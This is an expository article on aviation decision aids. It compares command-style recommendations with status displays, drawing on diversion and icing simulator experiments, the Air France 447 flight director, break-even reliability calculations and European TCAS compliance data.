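Seven of the eight pilots without AI support went to Berlin, which the computer did not recommend because its weather was slightly worse. None of the eight pilots given only recommendations did. The difference between the two groups in how many pilots chose Hanover is statistically significant (p = 0.02 on the researchers' one-sided test, about 0.04 on a two-sided one). Only two pilots in the recommendations group thought of the traffic, and both had at first ignored the recommendations and looked for their own options.

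The highlights may have influenced pilots too. The computer marked Berlin's slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. A display can therefore lead pilots to dismiss some options even when it leaves the choice to them. But with eight pilots in each group, the difference between the highlights and information-only groups could be due to chance.

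In this scenario, decision times did not differ significantly between the four versions, probably because pilots were in no hurry and compared airports carefully whichever version they had. After an engine failure in another scenario, pilots with recommendations alone decided about 85 seconds sooner than those with information only (p = 0.07). Thirty of the 32 pilots chose the same airport, Paris Charles de Gaulle, so deciding faster did not obviously lead to worse choices. The recommendations seem to have saved time when the choice was clear and made choices worse when the computer lacked a relevant fact.

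Pilots may comply with a recommendation even when it hasn't changed their decision. In a third scenario, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the Atlantic, and the computer recommended Casablanca. All but one of the 32 pilots chose it, but so did seven of the eight who had no AI support. Most of those who saw the recommendation would therefore probably have gone to Casablanca anyway.

The same scenario also shows how hard it is to set a standard for option quality. Four pilots who helped plan the experiment had expected to choose Faro or a return to Tenerife. Zhang and colleagues point out that most diversion decisions have no inherently right answer. In the Hamburg scenario, they avoided much of this difficulty by checking whether pilots had considered a fact that clearly mattered.

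### A route between two thunderstorms

An earlier experiment shows in more detail how a recommendation can affect a pilot's reasoning. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked thirty airline pilots to replan four flights around bad weather while thinking aloud. Ten pilots used each of three designs:

- With sketching only, pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the computer calculated fuel, arrival times and suitable altitudes.
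- With suggestions on request, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route that met them.
- With automatic suggestions, the computer also proposed a route as soon as it found a problem with the original one.

The suggestions were not commands, since all the pilots could draw a different route. For the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers chose weather for which the automatic suggestion was poor. The suggested route went east, between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge. The computer did not allow for this because it treated the forecast as certain. It also chose the eastern route because it had to avoid all turbulence and precipitation. When it could accept light turbulence and precipitation, it found a better route to the west.

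One of the ten pilots who had only the sketching tool chose the poor eastern route, compared with three of those who could request suggestions and four of those who received them automatically. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same study, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". This compares four pilots with one, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.3, two-sided exact test).

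Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who only sketched and three of those who could request suggestions. They were clearly not accepting the computer's route without thinking. But several of them rejected the western route solely because it had moderate turbulence on the last third of the flight. The computer's eastern route had become their default, and they returned to it without considering how uncertain the forecast was. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

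The first flight shows how early advice can narrow a pilot's search. The computer's suggested route passed close to the north side of a storm. Eighteen of the twenty pilots who could get suggestions took this route, compared with two of the ten who only sketched. Six of those ten flew further north to leave more room.

Layton and colleagues attribute this difference to how the pilots worked. Pilots who drew their route one leg at a time reached a point near the storm where they had to decide whether to keep going east or turn towards the destination. This choice led them to ask what would happen if the storm moved further north than forecast. The other pilots did not have to make it because they mostly looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country. Both routes were reasonable that day, so the narrower search did no harm, but on the Cheyenne flight pilots needed to ask that question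 about the storms.

The second flight shows the opposite effect. Going south around a storm looked good on the weather map but meant flying into headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who only sketched went south, using about 3% more fuel and taking about eight minutes longer, and three of them had never looked at the winds. Nineteen of the twenty pilots with access to suggestions went north. On the Cheyenne flight, one pilot who only sketched went all the way around the weather to the east and used 24% more fuel than the better western route would have. A computer can therefore lead pilots to better options when there are many possible routes and its criteria cover the facts that matter.

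Some choices depend on what the pilot values. On the fourth flight, a northern route saved about 2% in fuel and three minutes, but the storm was moving slowly towards it. With all three designs, some pilots chose north and others chose south, and Layton and colleagues do not treat either choice as wrong. A single recommended route would have made that trade-off for the pilot.

### Fewer options on the screen

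Advice could affect a decision by changing how dangerous a situation seems, or by changing which actions come to mind. St. John (1998), in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool*, tried to separate these effects with sixteen US Navy officers trained in air warfare. The officers looked at printed displays of aircraft near their ship for up to fifteen seconds each. They gave any orders they thought appropriate and rated how threatening each aircraft was. Every display included a list of possible responses, in one of three versions:

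- The full list ran from monitoring and warnings to preparing weapons.
- The short list contained only responses that suited the aircraft's presumed type. For a presumed commercial aircraft, it had just five defensive ones.
- The colour-coded list contained every response and marked the ones that suited the presumed type.

The officers knew they could give orders that were not on the list, but they still responded less assertively to presumed commercial aircraft with the short list than with the full one. Their threat ratings for the same aircraft did not differ significantly. This suggests that the short list affected the range of responses they considered more than their understanding of the situation. The short list influenced the eight more experienced officers as strongly as the other eight.

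The officers gave similar orders with the colour-coded list and the full list, even though the colours favoured the same responses as the short list. Leaving options out therefore had more effect than marking some as preferable. This is relevant to a command message, which leaves out every option but one. However, the lists made no significant difference for presumed enemy aircraft. The experiment is evidence that a display can narrow a decision. It doesn't show that the narrower decision was worse, because St. John had no standard for which orders were best, and a milder response to a commercial aircraft may well be the better one.

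Crocoll and Coury compared status messages with recommendations more directly in *Status or Recommendation* (1990). In a simulated air-defence task, they gave participants status information about an aircraft, a recommended response, both or neither. Accurate help of either kind improved performance, but inaccurate help did the least harm to participants who received only status information. They still had to choose a response themselves, so they had a chance to question the information. But answers were either right or wrong, so the experiment does not show what happens when a recommendation is acceptable but another option is better.

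### Why preference and trust are not enough

Pilots' opinions of a system are much easier to collect than evidence about the quality of the options, but they can be a poor substitute for it. In the video experiment by Stroeve and colleagues, eight of nine remote pilots preferred an advised route to bands of headings to avoid, and the pilots rated the route system as significantly more competent and trustworthy. However, they did not understand the traffic noticeably better with it. When asked to pick a diagram of the two aircraft's tracks, they were right 81% of the time with the route and 78% with the bands.

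The manoeuvres in the videos probably explain much of the preference. With the bands, the simulated pilot always turned to the nearest safe heading and turned back as soon as the bands allowed. In one encounter, the drone swung left and right and ended up alongside the other aircraft without getting past it. Some participants said they would have turned right early and passed behind, which the bands did not prevent. The drone did pass behind when it followed the advised route. The participants were therefore comparing a good manoeuvre with a poor one they might not have flown themselves.

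They also saw only two kinds of encounter, both of which the route system handled well. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that the bands could be more effective in other encounters. The earlier simulations they cite are better evidence of option quality because they measured outcomes. In those runs, aircraft with the route system never lost well clear, while aircraft with the bands did so in 25% of runs and flew nine times as much extra distance on average. But results like these also depend on how the simulated pilot uses the bands.

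Pilots' trust in the computer is a particularly weak measure when the problem involves information the computer lacks. A pilot who receives a clear recommendation to divert to airport A and finds nothing wrong with it might rate the computer highly if they haven't asked about the airport's fire engines.

### When an adequate action now is better

The main argument for commands is that a good option loses value while the pilot is looking for it. Suppose a command tells the pilot to make a descent that increases the vertical distance between two aircraft by 20 feet per second. With suggestive guidance, the pilot finds a better manoeuvre that increases it by 25 feet per second. In the invented response times used earlier, the aircraft changes its path after 12 seconds with a command and after 17 seconds with suggestive guidance. As a simplification,

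vertical distance gained = rate × (time available − response time).

| Time available (seconds) | Command: adequate manoeuvre (feet) | Suggestive guidance: better manoeuvre (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 960 | 1,075 |
| 40 | 560 | 575 |
| 25 | 260 | 200 |
| 20 | 160 | 75 |

The two give equal separation when 20(T − 12) = 25(T − 17), or at 37 seconds. With less time, the command gives more separation despite its worse manoeuvre, because the better manoeuvre needs more than 37 seconds to make up for the delay. The calculation favours suggestive guidance, because it assumes that a hurried pilot will find the better manoeuvre.

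Real warnings can fall on either side of such a limit. *Analysis of DAA Alerting and Guidance using reconstructed trajectories* (Theunissen, Schlössels and colleagues) describes a detect-and-avoid standard that gives a first alert about 75 seconds before a predicted loss of well clear and a more urgent one at about 25 seconds. The paper reconstructs eight collisions and near collisions to find when such a system would have alerted the pilots. In one of these, in 2015, an F-16 turned left and collided with a small Cessna near Moncks Corner, South Carolina. The turn came so late that the urgent alert would have sounded less than 15 seconds before the collision, leaving almost no time to compare manoeuvres.

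But coloured bands would have marked the headings to the F-16's left as dangerous more than a minute before the collision. Theunissen and colleagues think the bands would probably have kept the pilot from turning left. Suggestive guidance that appears early may therefore prevent some of the emergencies in which a command would be most useful.

Time pressure also weakens the decisions a crew would make without a command. One pilot in the diversion experiment by Zhang and colleagues said that a crew could spend hours on a structured decision but have fuel for only half an hour, and would then have to rely on gut feeling. Such a hurried guess may leave out more than a computer's recommendation, even if the recommendation is incomplete.

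A command also makes the pilot's response easier to predict. Stroeve and colleagues argue that designers can test and improve a system more reliably when it proposes one solution, because pilots can respond to bands in many ways. Predictability matters even more when both aircraft are manoeuvring, because if each pilot chose the manoeuvre that looked best, both might climb. Collision-avoidance systems on airliners therefore coordinate their resolution advisories so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

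## What does a wrong command cost, and how reliable must commands be?

A wrong command can leave a pilot worse off than no advice. Commands are worth having only if they are right often enough to make up for this, and the reliability needed depends heavily on how much time the pilot has. The pooled experiments on automation failure studied help that stopped working rather than help that was wrong. The clearest evidence on wrong help comes from simulated flights in icing conditions.

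### Two stalls with opposite recoveries

Ice on a wing disturbs the airflow and can make the wing stall, meaning it loses much of its lift. Ice can also build up on the tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back of the aircraft. The tailplane normally pushes the tail down, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. If it stalls, the tail can rise abruptly, pitching the nose towards the ground.

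To recover from a wing stall, a pilot pushes the controls forward and adds power. To recover from a tailplane stall, the pilot pulls back and usually raises the flaps, because lowered flaps increase the load on the tailplane. Each recovery makes the other stall worse, because pulling back keeps a stalled wing stalled and pushing forward with a stalled tailplane steepens the dive.

Pilots may have little evidence for deciding which kind of stall they face. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detect and diagnose ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots cannot always see the tailplane, especially at night, and they have to suspect ice before they look. AOPA's *Ice advice* says that tailplane stalls seem to be rare and that many pilots are unfamiliar with them.

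### Twenty approaches in ice

In an experiment published in 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested whether a computer could help pilots deal with icing. They divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups of nine. The baseline group had no advice, the status group had a display showing where the ice was, and the command group had a display showing what to do about it.

Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches: eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The moving simulator reproduced symptoms such as vibration in the airframe or the controls, so pilots had some evidence to check the display against. The advice was right 70% of the time. The researchers also varied when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

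Bragg and colleagues, whose co-authors include Sarter, report how often the aircraft stalled.

| Advice | Stall frequency |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 30.00% |
| Accurate | 18.08% |
| Inaccurate | 88.89% |

Accurate advice reduced stalls by about 12 percentage points and inaccurate advice increased them by about 59, a change roughly five times as large. These figures combine the status and command groups. Both displays improved performance when they were right and reduced it below the baseline when they were wrong. But Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command, and that it also did more harm when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

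A likely reason, as in Crocoll and Coury's air-defence task, is that people given a status message still have to choose a response, which gives them a chance to question the information. A pilot told that there is ice on the tailplane may realise that the vibration doesn't fit, but can follow an instruction to pull back without asking where the ice is. A mistake in either display is harder to notice in unfamiliar conditions, because a pilot who has never felt a tailplane stall has little experience to check the display against.

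The experiment was small, and its advice was wrong far more often than an airline would accept. Each error could still do as much harm in airline service, or more, because pilots whose equipment has been right for years might follow a wrong command more readily than pilots who see frequent mistakes and have reason to be wary.

Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot has to respond immediately, as in a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They prefer a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when there is more time. A stall on approach is both urgent and very dangerous to get wrong, so their advice supports both displays in the case the experiment tested. Sarter and Schroeder were more cautious, and concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the automation's advice is perfectly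 reliable.

### Following bad advice and missing what it leaves out

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem that the automation did not report (an error of omission). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that studies have found both in settings such as aviation. It suggests that people may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of the error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

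The icing experiment is evidence of commission errors. Pilots in the baseline group faced the same kinds of ice and felt the same symptoms, yet they stalled about a third as often as pilots given wrong advice. Task difficulty therefore can't explain most of the stalls that followed wrong advice.

In the Hamburg diversion scenario, most pilots who received only recommendations overlooked the traffic that was filling up Hanover. This is close to an error of omission, but it is also partly one of commission because the pilots were following a recommendation. A cleaner test would use equipment that fails to report a fault the pilot could see on another instrument. The experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, in which the automation missed conflicts, is closer to this, but its participants were students, not pilots.

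An ice detector could cause omissions in a similar way. Most pilots in the survey looked for ice when they had a reason to suspect it. If they come to treat the detector's alert as that reason, they could stop looking when there is no alert.

The bias seems to be much larger in some tasks than in others. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer advice in pathology, cites a meta-analysis of medical research in which wrong advice made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. In the icing simulator, wrong advice roughly tripled the rate of stalls. Time pressure might explain the difference, since a pilot in a stall near the ground, unlike most doctors reading a heart trace, usually can't look again. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. It also cites a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis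 when the computer disagreed, which fits the greater harm that Sarter and Schroeder found in unfamiliar icing conditions.

### A display of limits instead of a diagnosis

NASA later tested a different kind of help for pilots flying in icing conditions, in *Piloted Simulation to Evaluate the Utility of a Real Time Envelope Protection*. Its system, ICEPro, estimated how ice had changed the aircraft's safe flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the pilot can keep control. It added cues and alerts to the pilot's displays. Twenty-nine pilots flew the same approach and missed approach with simulated icing, one group with ICEPro and a control group without.

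Pilots with ICEPro had fewer potentially hazardous upsets, in which the aircraft departs from controlled flight. When an upset began, they had less exposure to loss of control. The extra displays did not measurably change workload. Pilots said in questionnaires that the cues greatly improved their awareness of danger, but the questionnaires recorded their opinions and did not test what they knew.

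Cues about limits resemble suggestive guidance. They may help even before anyone knows which surface has ice on it, because a pilot who slows down less or banks less steeply may never need either stall recovery. Sarter and Schroeder's command display instead told pilots how to recover once the aircraft had stalled, so the results do not show that ICEPro would have worked better than that display.

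The ICEPro test compared pilots who had the cues with pilots who did not, so it measured the system's benefit but not the harm a wrong cue could do. If ICEPro failed to detect ice and displayed limits that were too loose, a pilot might fly closer to a stall than a careful pilot with no limits displayed.

### The flight director on Air France 447

Wrong commands in real flights are harder to study because investigators have to infer what pilots saw and why they acted. Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation authority, examined the crash in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

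Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and within a minute the pilot flying had climbed until the aircraft stalled. He never made the sustained nose-down input needed to recover. Investigators also examined the flight director, whose green bars are a form of command message. The bars show a pilot how to move the controls to reach a target, such as a certain rate of climb.

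After the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, the bars disappeared and came back several times. The flight recorder did not store their position, so BEA reconstructed it from other data and was less certain about some periods than others.

| Time | Target behind the vertical guidance |
|---|---|
| 2:10:17–2:10:21 | Return to the cruising altitude |
| 2:10:26–2:10:36 | Climb at 6,000 feet per minute |
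| 2:10:42–2:10:43 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:10:47–2:11:40 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |
| 2:12:52–2:12:58 | Climb at 1,400 feet per minute |

The bars also appeared for about a second at 2:13:57. The aircraft hit the water at 2:14:28.

BEA attributes the pilot's excessive first inputs to surprise and shock, made worse by a lack of practice at flying by hand at high altitude. It does not attribute the start of the climb to the flight director, or list the flight director among the possible reasons he kept the nose up, which include attention to the aircraft's roll and a wish to climb out of the cloud. When the bars returned with the target of 6,000 feet per minute, the command was first to lower the nose, and his inputs were consistent with that. The command then changed to raising the nose.

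The most important period began at 2:10:47, when the bars reappeared and commanded a slightly higher nose. Four seconds later, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow the horizontal bar as it moved. The bar may have led him to hold the nose about 12.5 degrees up, an angle he could also have remembered from the procedure for a stall warning just after take-off. That procedure did not suit high altitude, but because it agreed with the bars, both could have seemed right.

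BEA says "it seems likely that the flight director exerted an influence", but also that it is not certain the crew followed the bars while the stall warning was sounding. Its list of causes includes the flight director as one of six possible reasons why the crew did not act on the warning. Others include a lack of training with stalls, earlier warnings that were too brief to seem real, and confusion between a stall and flying too fast.

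AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) makes a stronger claim. It also states that the bars prompted nose-up inputs every time they were visible, which doesn't match BEA's account of the instruction to lower the nose. The bars cannot have guided most of the pilot's later inputs, because they were visible for only about seven seconds of the flight's last two minutes and 48 seconds.

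The flight director was working, but it was guiding the pilots toward a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, which made no sense in a stall. Under the procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots should switch it off, but the crew never began that procedure. BEA adds that the bars may have gained credibility when they disappeared and then returned, because this implied that the information was valid again.

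BEA asked EASA to review whether pilots should have to switch the flight director back on after the bars disappear. It also asked EASA to review the display so that the bars either disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning. The second change would remove a command when another system on the aircraft has already produced evidence that the command is wrong, but it would not help with errors that no other system can detect.

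### The break-even reliability

Perfect reliability is a stricter requirement than a command needs to meet in order to help on average. Suppose that a correct command improves the outcome by *B* compared with a status message, and that a wrong command makes it worse by *C*. If the proportion of correct commands is *p*, then

average gain from using commands = pB − (1 − p)C.

The gain is positive when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

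p > C / (B + C).

The same bad data would often make the status message wrong too. If the traffic computer in the night-time conflict receives a false altitude for the other aircraft, it will display that altitude and may also command a dangerous descent. *C* is therefore only the extra harm from the command, beyond what the false display would cause alone.

In an invented example, a correct command gives 100 feet more separation than a status message, and a wrong one gives 900 feet less. The break-even reliability is 900 / (100 + 900), or 90%. Commands that are right 95% of the time gain 50 feet on average, and commands that are right 85% of the time lose 50 feet. Only the ratio of *C* to *B* affects the break-even point, so a gain of one foot and a loss of nine would also give 90%.

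The formula also works for comparing advice with no advice. In the icing experiment, accurate advice reduced the stall rate by 11.92 percentage points and inaccurate advice raised it by 58.89, so advice would need to be about 83% reliable to break even. At the 70% reliability the pilots experienced, these rates imply stalls in about 39% of approaches, compared with 30% for the baseline group. These estimates are rough because they assume the rates apply equally to all approaches. They also combine status and command displays. Wrong commands did more harm than wrong status information, so commands alone would need to be more reliable to break even, unless correct commands also helped more.

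### When there is no time to decide

A pilot with plenty of time will usually find a good manoeuvre from a status message, so a correct command adds little. With less time, more pilots fail to decide soon enough, so *B* grows. The next table uses invented numbers to show how many conflicts out of 100 are resolved safely when the computer is right. It assumes that a wrong command always leads to 40 fewer safe outcomes than a wrong status message.

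| Time available (seconds) | Safe with command | Safe with status message | B | C | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 99 | 97 | 2 | 40 | 95% |
| 40 | 98 | 90 | 8 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 | 94 | 42 | 52 | 40 | 43% |

In the invented response times used earlier, the aircraft changed its path 22 seconds after a status message appeared and 12 seconds after a command. With only 20 seconds available, a typical pilot would change path too late after a status message but in time after a command, so the command helps far more than it did when a minute was available.

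The last row probably overstates how reliable commands must be, because it keeps *C* at 40. A pilot with 20 seconds has little chance of discovering that a status message is wrong, so pilots might do almost equally badly with either display when its information is wrong. If *C* fell to 10, the break-even reliability would be only 16%.

This result does not justify building such a system, because pilots would soon learn to ignore a command that was wrong more often than it was right, and the benefit would disappear. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* distinguishes misuse, which is accepting incorrect advice, from disuse, which is rejecting correct advice. The formula treats *B* and *C* as fixed, but frequent errors encourage disuse, which reduces *B*. *Transparent systems, opaque results* lists three other influences on how much people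 rely on an aid: how hard the problem is, how well they can understand what the automation is doing, and whether it only diagnoses the situation or also recommends an action.

### What the average leaves out

Commands can help on average and still cause rare disasters. Suppose that a correct command saves a little time, worth one unit, and that a wrong one leads to a loss of 100,000 units. The break-even reliability is then 99.999%, and a slight error in estimating the loss or the failure rate could change whether the commands are worth using. Testing can't easily show that a system is this reliable. A system that is wrong once in a hundred times has about a 5% chance of being right 300 times in a row, and ruling out an error rate of one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 trials without a mistake. An airline might also reasonably refuse a small average gain that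 came with a small chance of a crash.

Pilots can catch some errors, which reduces *C*. In the example with a gain of 100 feet and a loss of 900, suppose checking each command halves the loss. If checking took no time, the break-even reliability would fall from 90% to 82%. But checking also delays correct commands. If the delay halved the gain to 50 feet, the break-even reliability would return to 90%. Checking lowers the required reliability only if it reduces the harm from wrong commands by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit of correct ones. A quick look at one independent instrument might do this, but working out the whole manoeuvre again probably would not.

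A single reliability figure can also combine situations in which the command works well with others in which it doesn't. Suppose 80% of situations are familiar and the command is right in 99% of them, but it is right in only 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Its overall reliability is 91%, just above the break-even point of 90%. With the same gain of 100 feet when it is right and loss of 900 feet when it is wrong, the command gains an average of 90 feet in familiar situations and loses an average of 300 feet in unfamiliar ones, for an overall average gain of 12 feet.

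Even that small gain depends on errors doing the same harm in all conditions, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did more harm in unfamiliar icing conditions. If a wrong command there led to a loss of 1,200 feet instead of 900, the average loss in unfamiliar situations would be 420 feet, and the overall gain of 12 feet would become a loss of 12 feet, even though the command would still be right 91% of the time. Showing pilots the computer's confidence estimate might help them know when to be careful, but only if that estimate also fell in unfamiliar conditions.

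## What do collision-avoidance commands show in real flights?

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which issues commands to pilots. Radar records how crews respond. Many pilots respond late, weakly or not at all. Some have good reasons, because TCAS also issues commands when the aircraft are safely separated.

### From "traffic" to "climb"

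TCAS tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and estimates the time to closest approach. It first issues a traffic advisory, a status message that helps the crew find the other aircraft and prepares them to act. If the conflict continues, it issues a resolution advisory (Londner and Moss, 2017, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*). According to OPSGROUP, a trade website, a resolution advisory typically comes within the last 25 seconds before closest approach, though TCAS alerts earlier at high altitude.

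"Climb" and "descend" advisories call for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, and "level off" calls for zero. On many displays, a green band marks the rate to fly and a red band marks the rates to avoid. Some advisories only rule out certain rates, so they are closer to suggestive guidance than to a command.

The software also assumes that pilots start the manoeuvre after five seconds, or after 2.5 seconds if the advisory changes, according to SKYbrary's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* (2025).

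### Why each crew's best choice can fail

Because TCAS coordinates its commands when both aircraft have it, a pilot can't judge a manoeuvre without knowing what the other crew will do.

Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude. TCAS tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first aircraft is heavy and can climb at only 500 feet per minute, but either aircraft can descend at 1,500. After 15 seconds of manoeuvring, ignoring the time it takes to change speed, the vertical distance between them would be:

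| First aircraft | Second aircraft descends as commanded | Second aircraft stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs as commanded | 500 feet | 125 feet |
| Descends instead | 0 feet | 375 feet |

Descending looks better to a pilot who expects the other aircraft to stay level. If *q* is the probability that the other crew obeys its command, climbing gives an average separation of 125 + 375*q* feet and descending gives 375 − 375*q* feet. Obeying the command to climb is therefore better whenever *q* is above one third, even though the aircraft climbs poorly.

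Two crews faced a real conflict of this kind on 1 July 2002, near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet. The air traffic controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, who did not know about the command to the 757. The aircraft collided less than a minute later, killing all 71 people on both planes.

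The controller's instruction would have separated the aircraft if the 757 had stayed level, but the 757 was descending too. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Today's international rules are clearer. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) explains that pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and that they must never manoeuvre against it. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or terrain take priority over the advisory, but a controller's instruction does not.

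EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, also reports that TCAS version 7.0 could fail to reverse its commands if one crew ignored its advisory and the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. Version 7.1 can detect that a crew isn't complying and reverse the other crew's advisory, but only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four seconds remain before closest approach. It therefore still depends on that other crew responding quickly to a second command.

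### A year of European radar data

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) gives the most detailed European figures. Twelve months of radar data, covering more than nine million flight hours in Europe's busiest airspace, included 1,084 encounters with a resolution advisory. Both aircraft received one in only 172 of these, so the argument from coordination applies directly to about one encounter in six.

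Michalski and Drozdowski analysed first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and graded them by two methods. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed time with the speed the advisory requires. Method B allows for a pilot reaction time of five seconds, then a normal rate of acceleration, and an error of 300 feet per minute in the radar data.

The difference matters most for "level off" advisories. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,400 feet per minute when the advisory comes. A pilot who responds exactly as TCAS expects will still be climbing at about 950 feet per minute eight seconds later. Method A counts this as flying in the opposite direction, while Method B counts it as following the advisory.

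The table gives the results at eight seconds for the 1,029 advisories that both methods could grade.

| Advisory | Method | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb (148) | A | 22% | 57% | – | 18% | 3% |
| | B | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend (122) | A | 25% | 65% | – | 6% | 4% |
| | B | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off (759) | A | 43% | 11% | – | 42% | 5% |
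| | B | 63% | 28% | 4% | 0% | 5% |
| All (1,029) | A | 38% | 24% | – | 34% | 4% |
| | B | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

*What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an early article on the data, reported that for 58% of advisories, crews either did not follow the instruction or flew in the opposite direction. Under Method B, very few crews appear to have flown in the opposite direction. Most of the responses counted as opposite came from aircraft that had not yet finished levelling off.

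By either method, only about a third of crews at most properly followed "climb" and "descend" advisories, and by Method B, nearly a quarter did not respond. Compliance was low even when crews had more time. Among "climb" advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds, crews were properly following only 21% at that point by both methods. By Method B, airline crews followed 59% of all advisories, compared with 40% for crews of business aircraft.

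Radar can't measure response times precisely. It updates about every four seconds, so the eight-second check may happen several seconds late, giving pilots more time to respond. Smoothing in the tracking software can also make pilots seem slower to respond than they were, because changes of speed appear late.

Crews who followed "climb" or "descend" also passed further from the other aircraft. In close encounters with a "descend" advisory, the average vertical distance was 393 feet when they followed it and 250 feet when they did not respond. But these averages come from five and nine cases, respectively, and leave out encounters that ended with more than 1,000 feet between the aircraft. For "level off", distance was not clearly related to compliance, probably because many of these aircraft were already going to level off 1,000 feet apart.

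Some crews would not have received a command at all because their TCAS was set to give traffic advisories only. In a 14-day sample, 0.6% of airline flights spent at least five minutes in this mode at or above about 10,000 feet. Michalski and Drozdowski think most of these crews had selected the wrong mode.

### Why earlier rates range so widely

Older estimates of non-compliance run from 1% to more than half, largely because researchers counted different things.

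| Evidence | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot questionnaires, 1993 | Commands that pilots intentionally did not follow | 24.7% not followed |
| European radar, 2009 | "Climb" and "descend" | 59% followed |
| US radar, 2010 | "Climb" and "descend" | 41% and 59% followed |
| European en-route data, 2011 | Wrong speed, no reaction or opposite direction | 35% not followed correctly |
| Airline-association databases | Reports found by keyword | 1% not followed in Europe, 4% worldwide |
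| US radar, 2008–2016 | "Climb" and "descend" | 56% followed |
| Pilot survey, 2017 | Pilots' own recollections | About 11% not followed |

The 56% comes from Londner and Moss, who analysed 80,955 encounters. They counted a crew as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski generally required at least 1,200 feet per minute for a "climb", and checked after eight or twelve seconds. Many of the "weak" responses in Europe might therefore have counted as compliance in the United States.

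The airspace also differs, since most of the American radars cover busy airports, where aircraft often approach parallel runways side by side. Excluding those approaches raises the response rate from 56% to 62%. Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis in which 51% of American advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. American guidance also lets crews decline an advisory if they have definitely identified the other aircraft by sight and can stay safely clear of it. The international rules that EUROCONTROL describes make no such exception.

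The figures can't show whether compliance has improved over time, and a low rate doesn't necessarily mean a high risk of collision. However, Londner and Moss also found that crews were less likely to respond in some of the encounters where responding would help most. Their simulations of dangerous encounters produced a higher collision risk when each encounter had its own response probability than when every encounter used the average.

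### What pilots see and what TCAS knows

A pilot who checks a command before obeying it is treating it as one more piece of information. According to Pritchett and Hansman's *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (1997), pilots may do this because they worry that the system will fail, think it lacks information they have, or trust their own judgement more.

In earlier simulations of parallel approaches, pilots did not conform to the commands of a modified TCAS in 40% of approaches, and these approaches had more losses of separation. A later experiment suggests one reason. Twelve participants, none of them airline pilots, watched for an aircraft straying from the parallel approach. Without an automatic alert, they reacted closer to the moment the other aircraft met whichever danger criterion the display showed. Pilots may therefore doubt a command if their traffic display leads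 them to judge danger differently from the software.

Seeing the other aircraft can cause the same problem. In EUROCONTROL's 2017 survey of 3,800 respondents, visual contact was the most common reason for not following an advisory, at 45% of answers. In one incident, the crew of a BAe 125 business jet saw a small Cessna ahead but did not realise that it was descending too. They ignored the TCAS command to climb and continued their approach. Thirteen seconds later, TCAS changed the command to "descend", and the two aircraft passed at the same altitude, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Following the first command would have put more than 250 feet between them.

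But visual contact can't explain all the noncompliance. If it were the main cause, crews should comply more often at high altitude, where aircraft close faster and are harder to see in time. By Method A, crews above about 29,000 feet followed only 14% of "climb" advisories and 17% of "descend" advisories.

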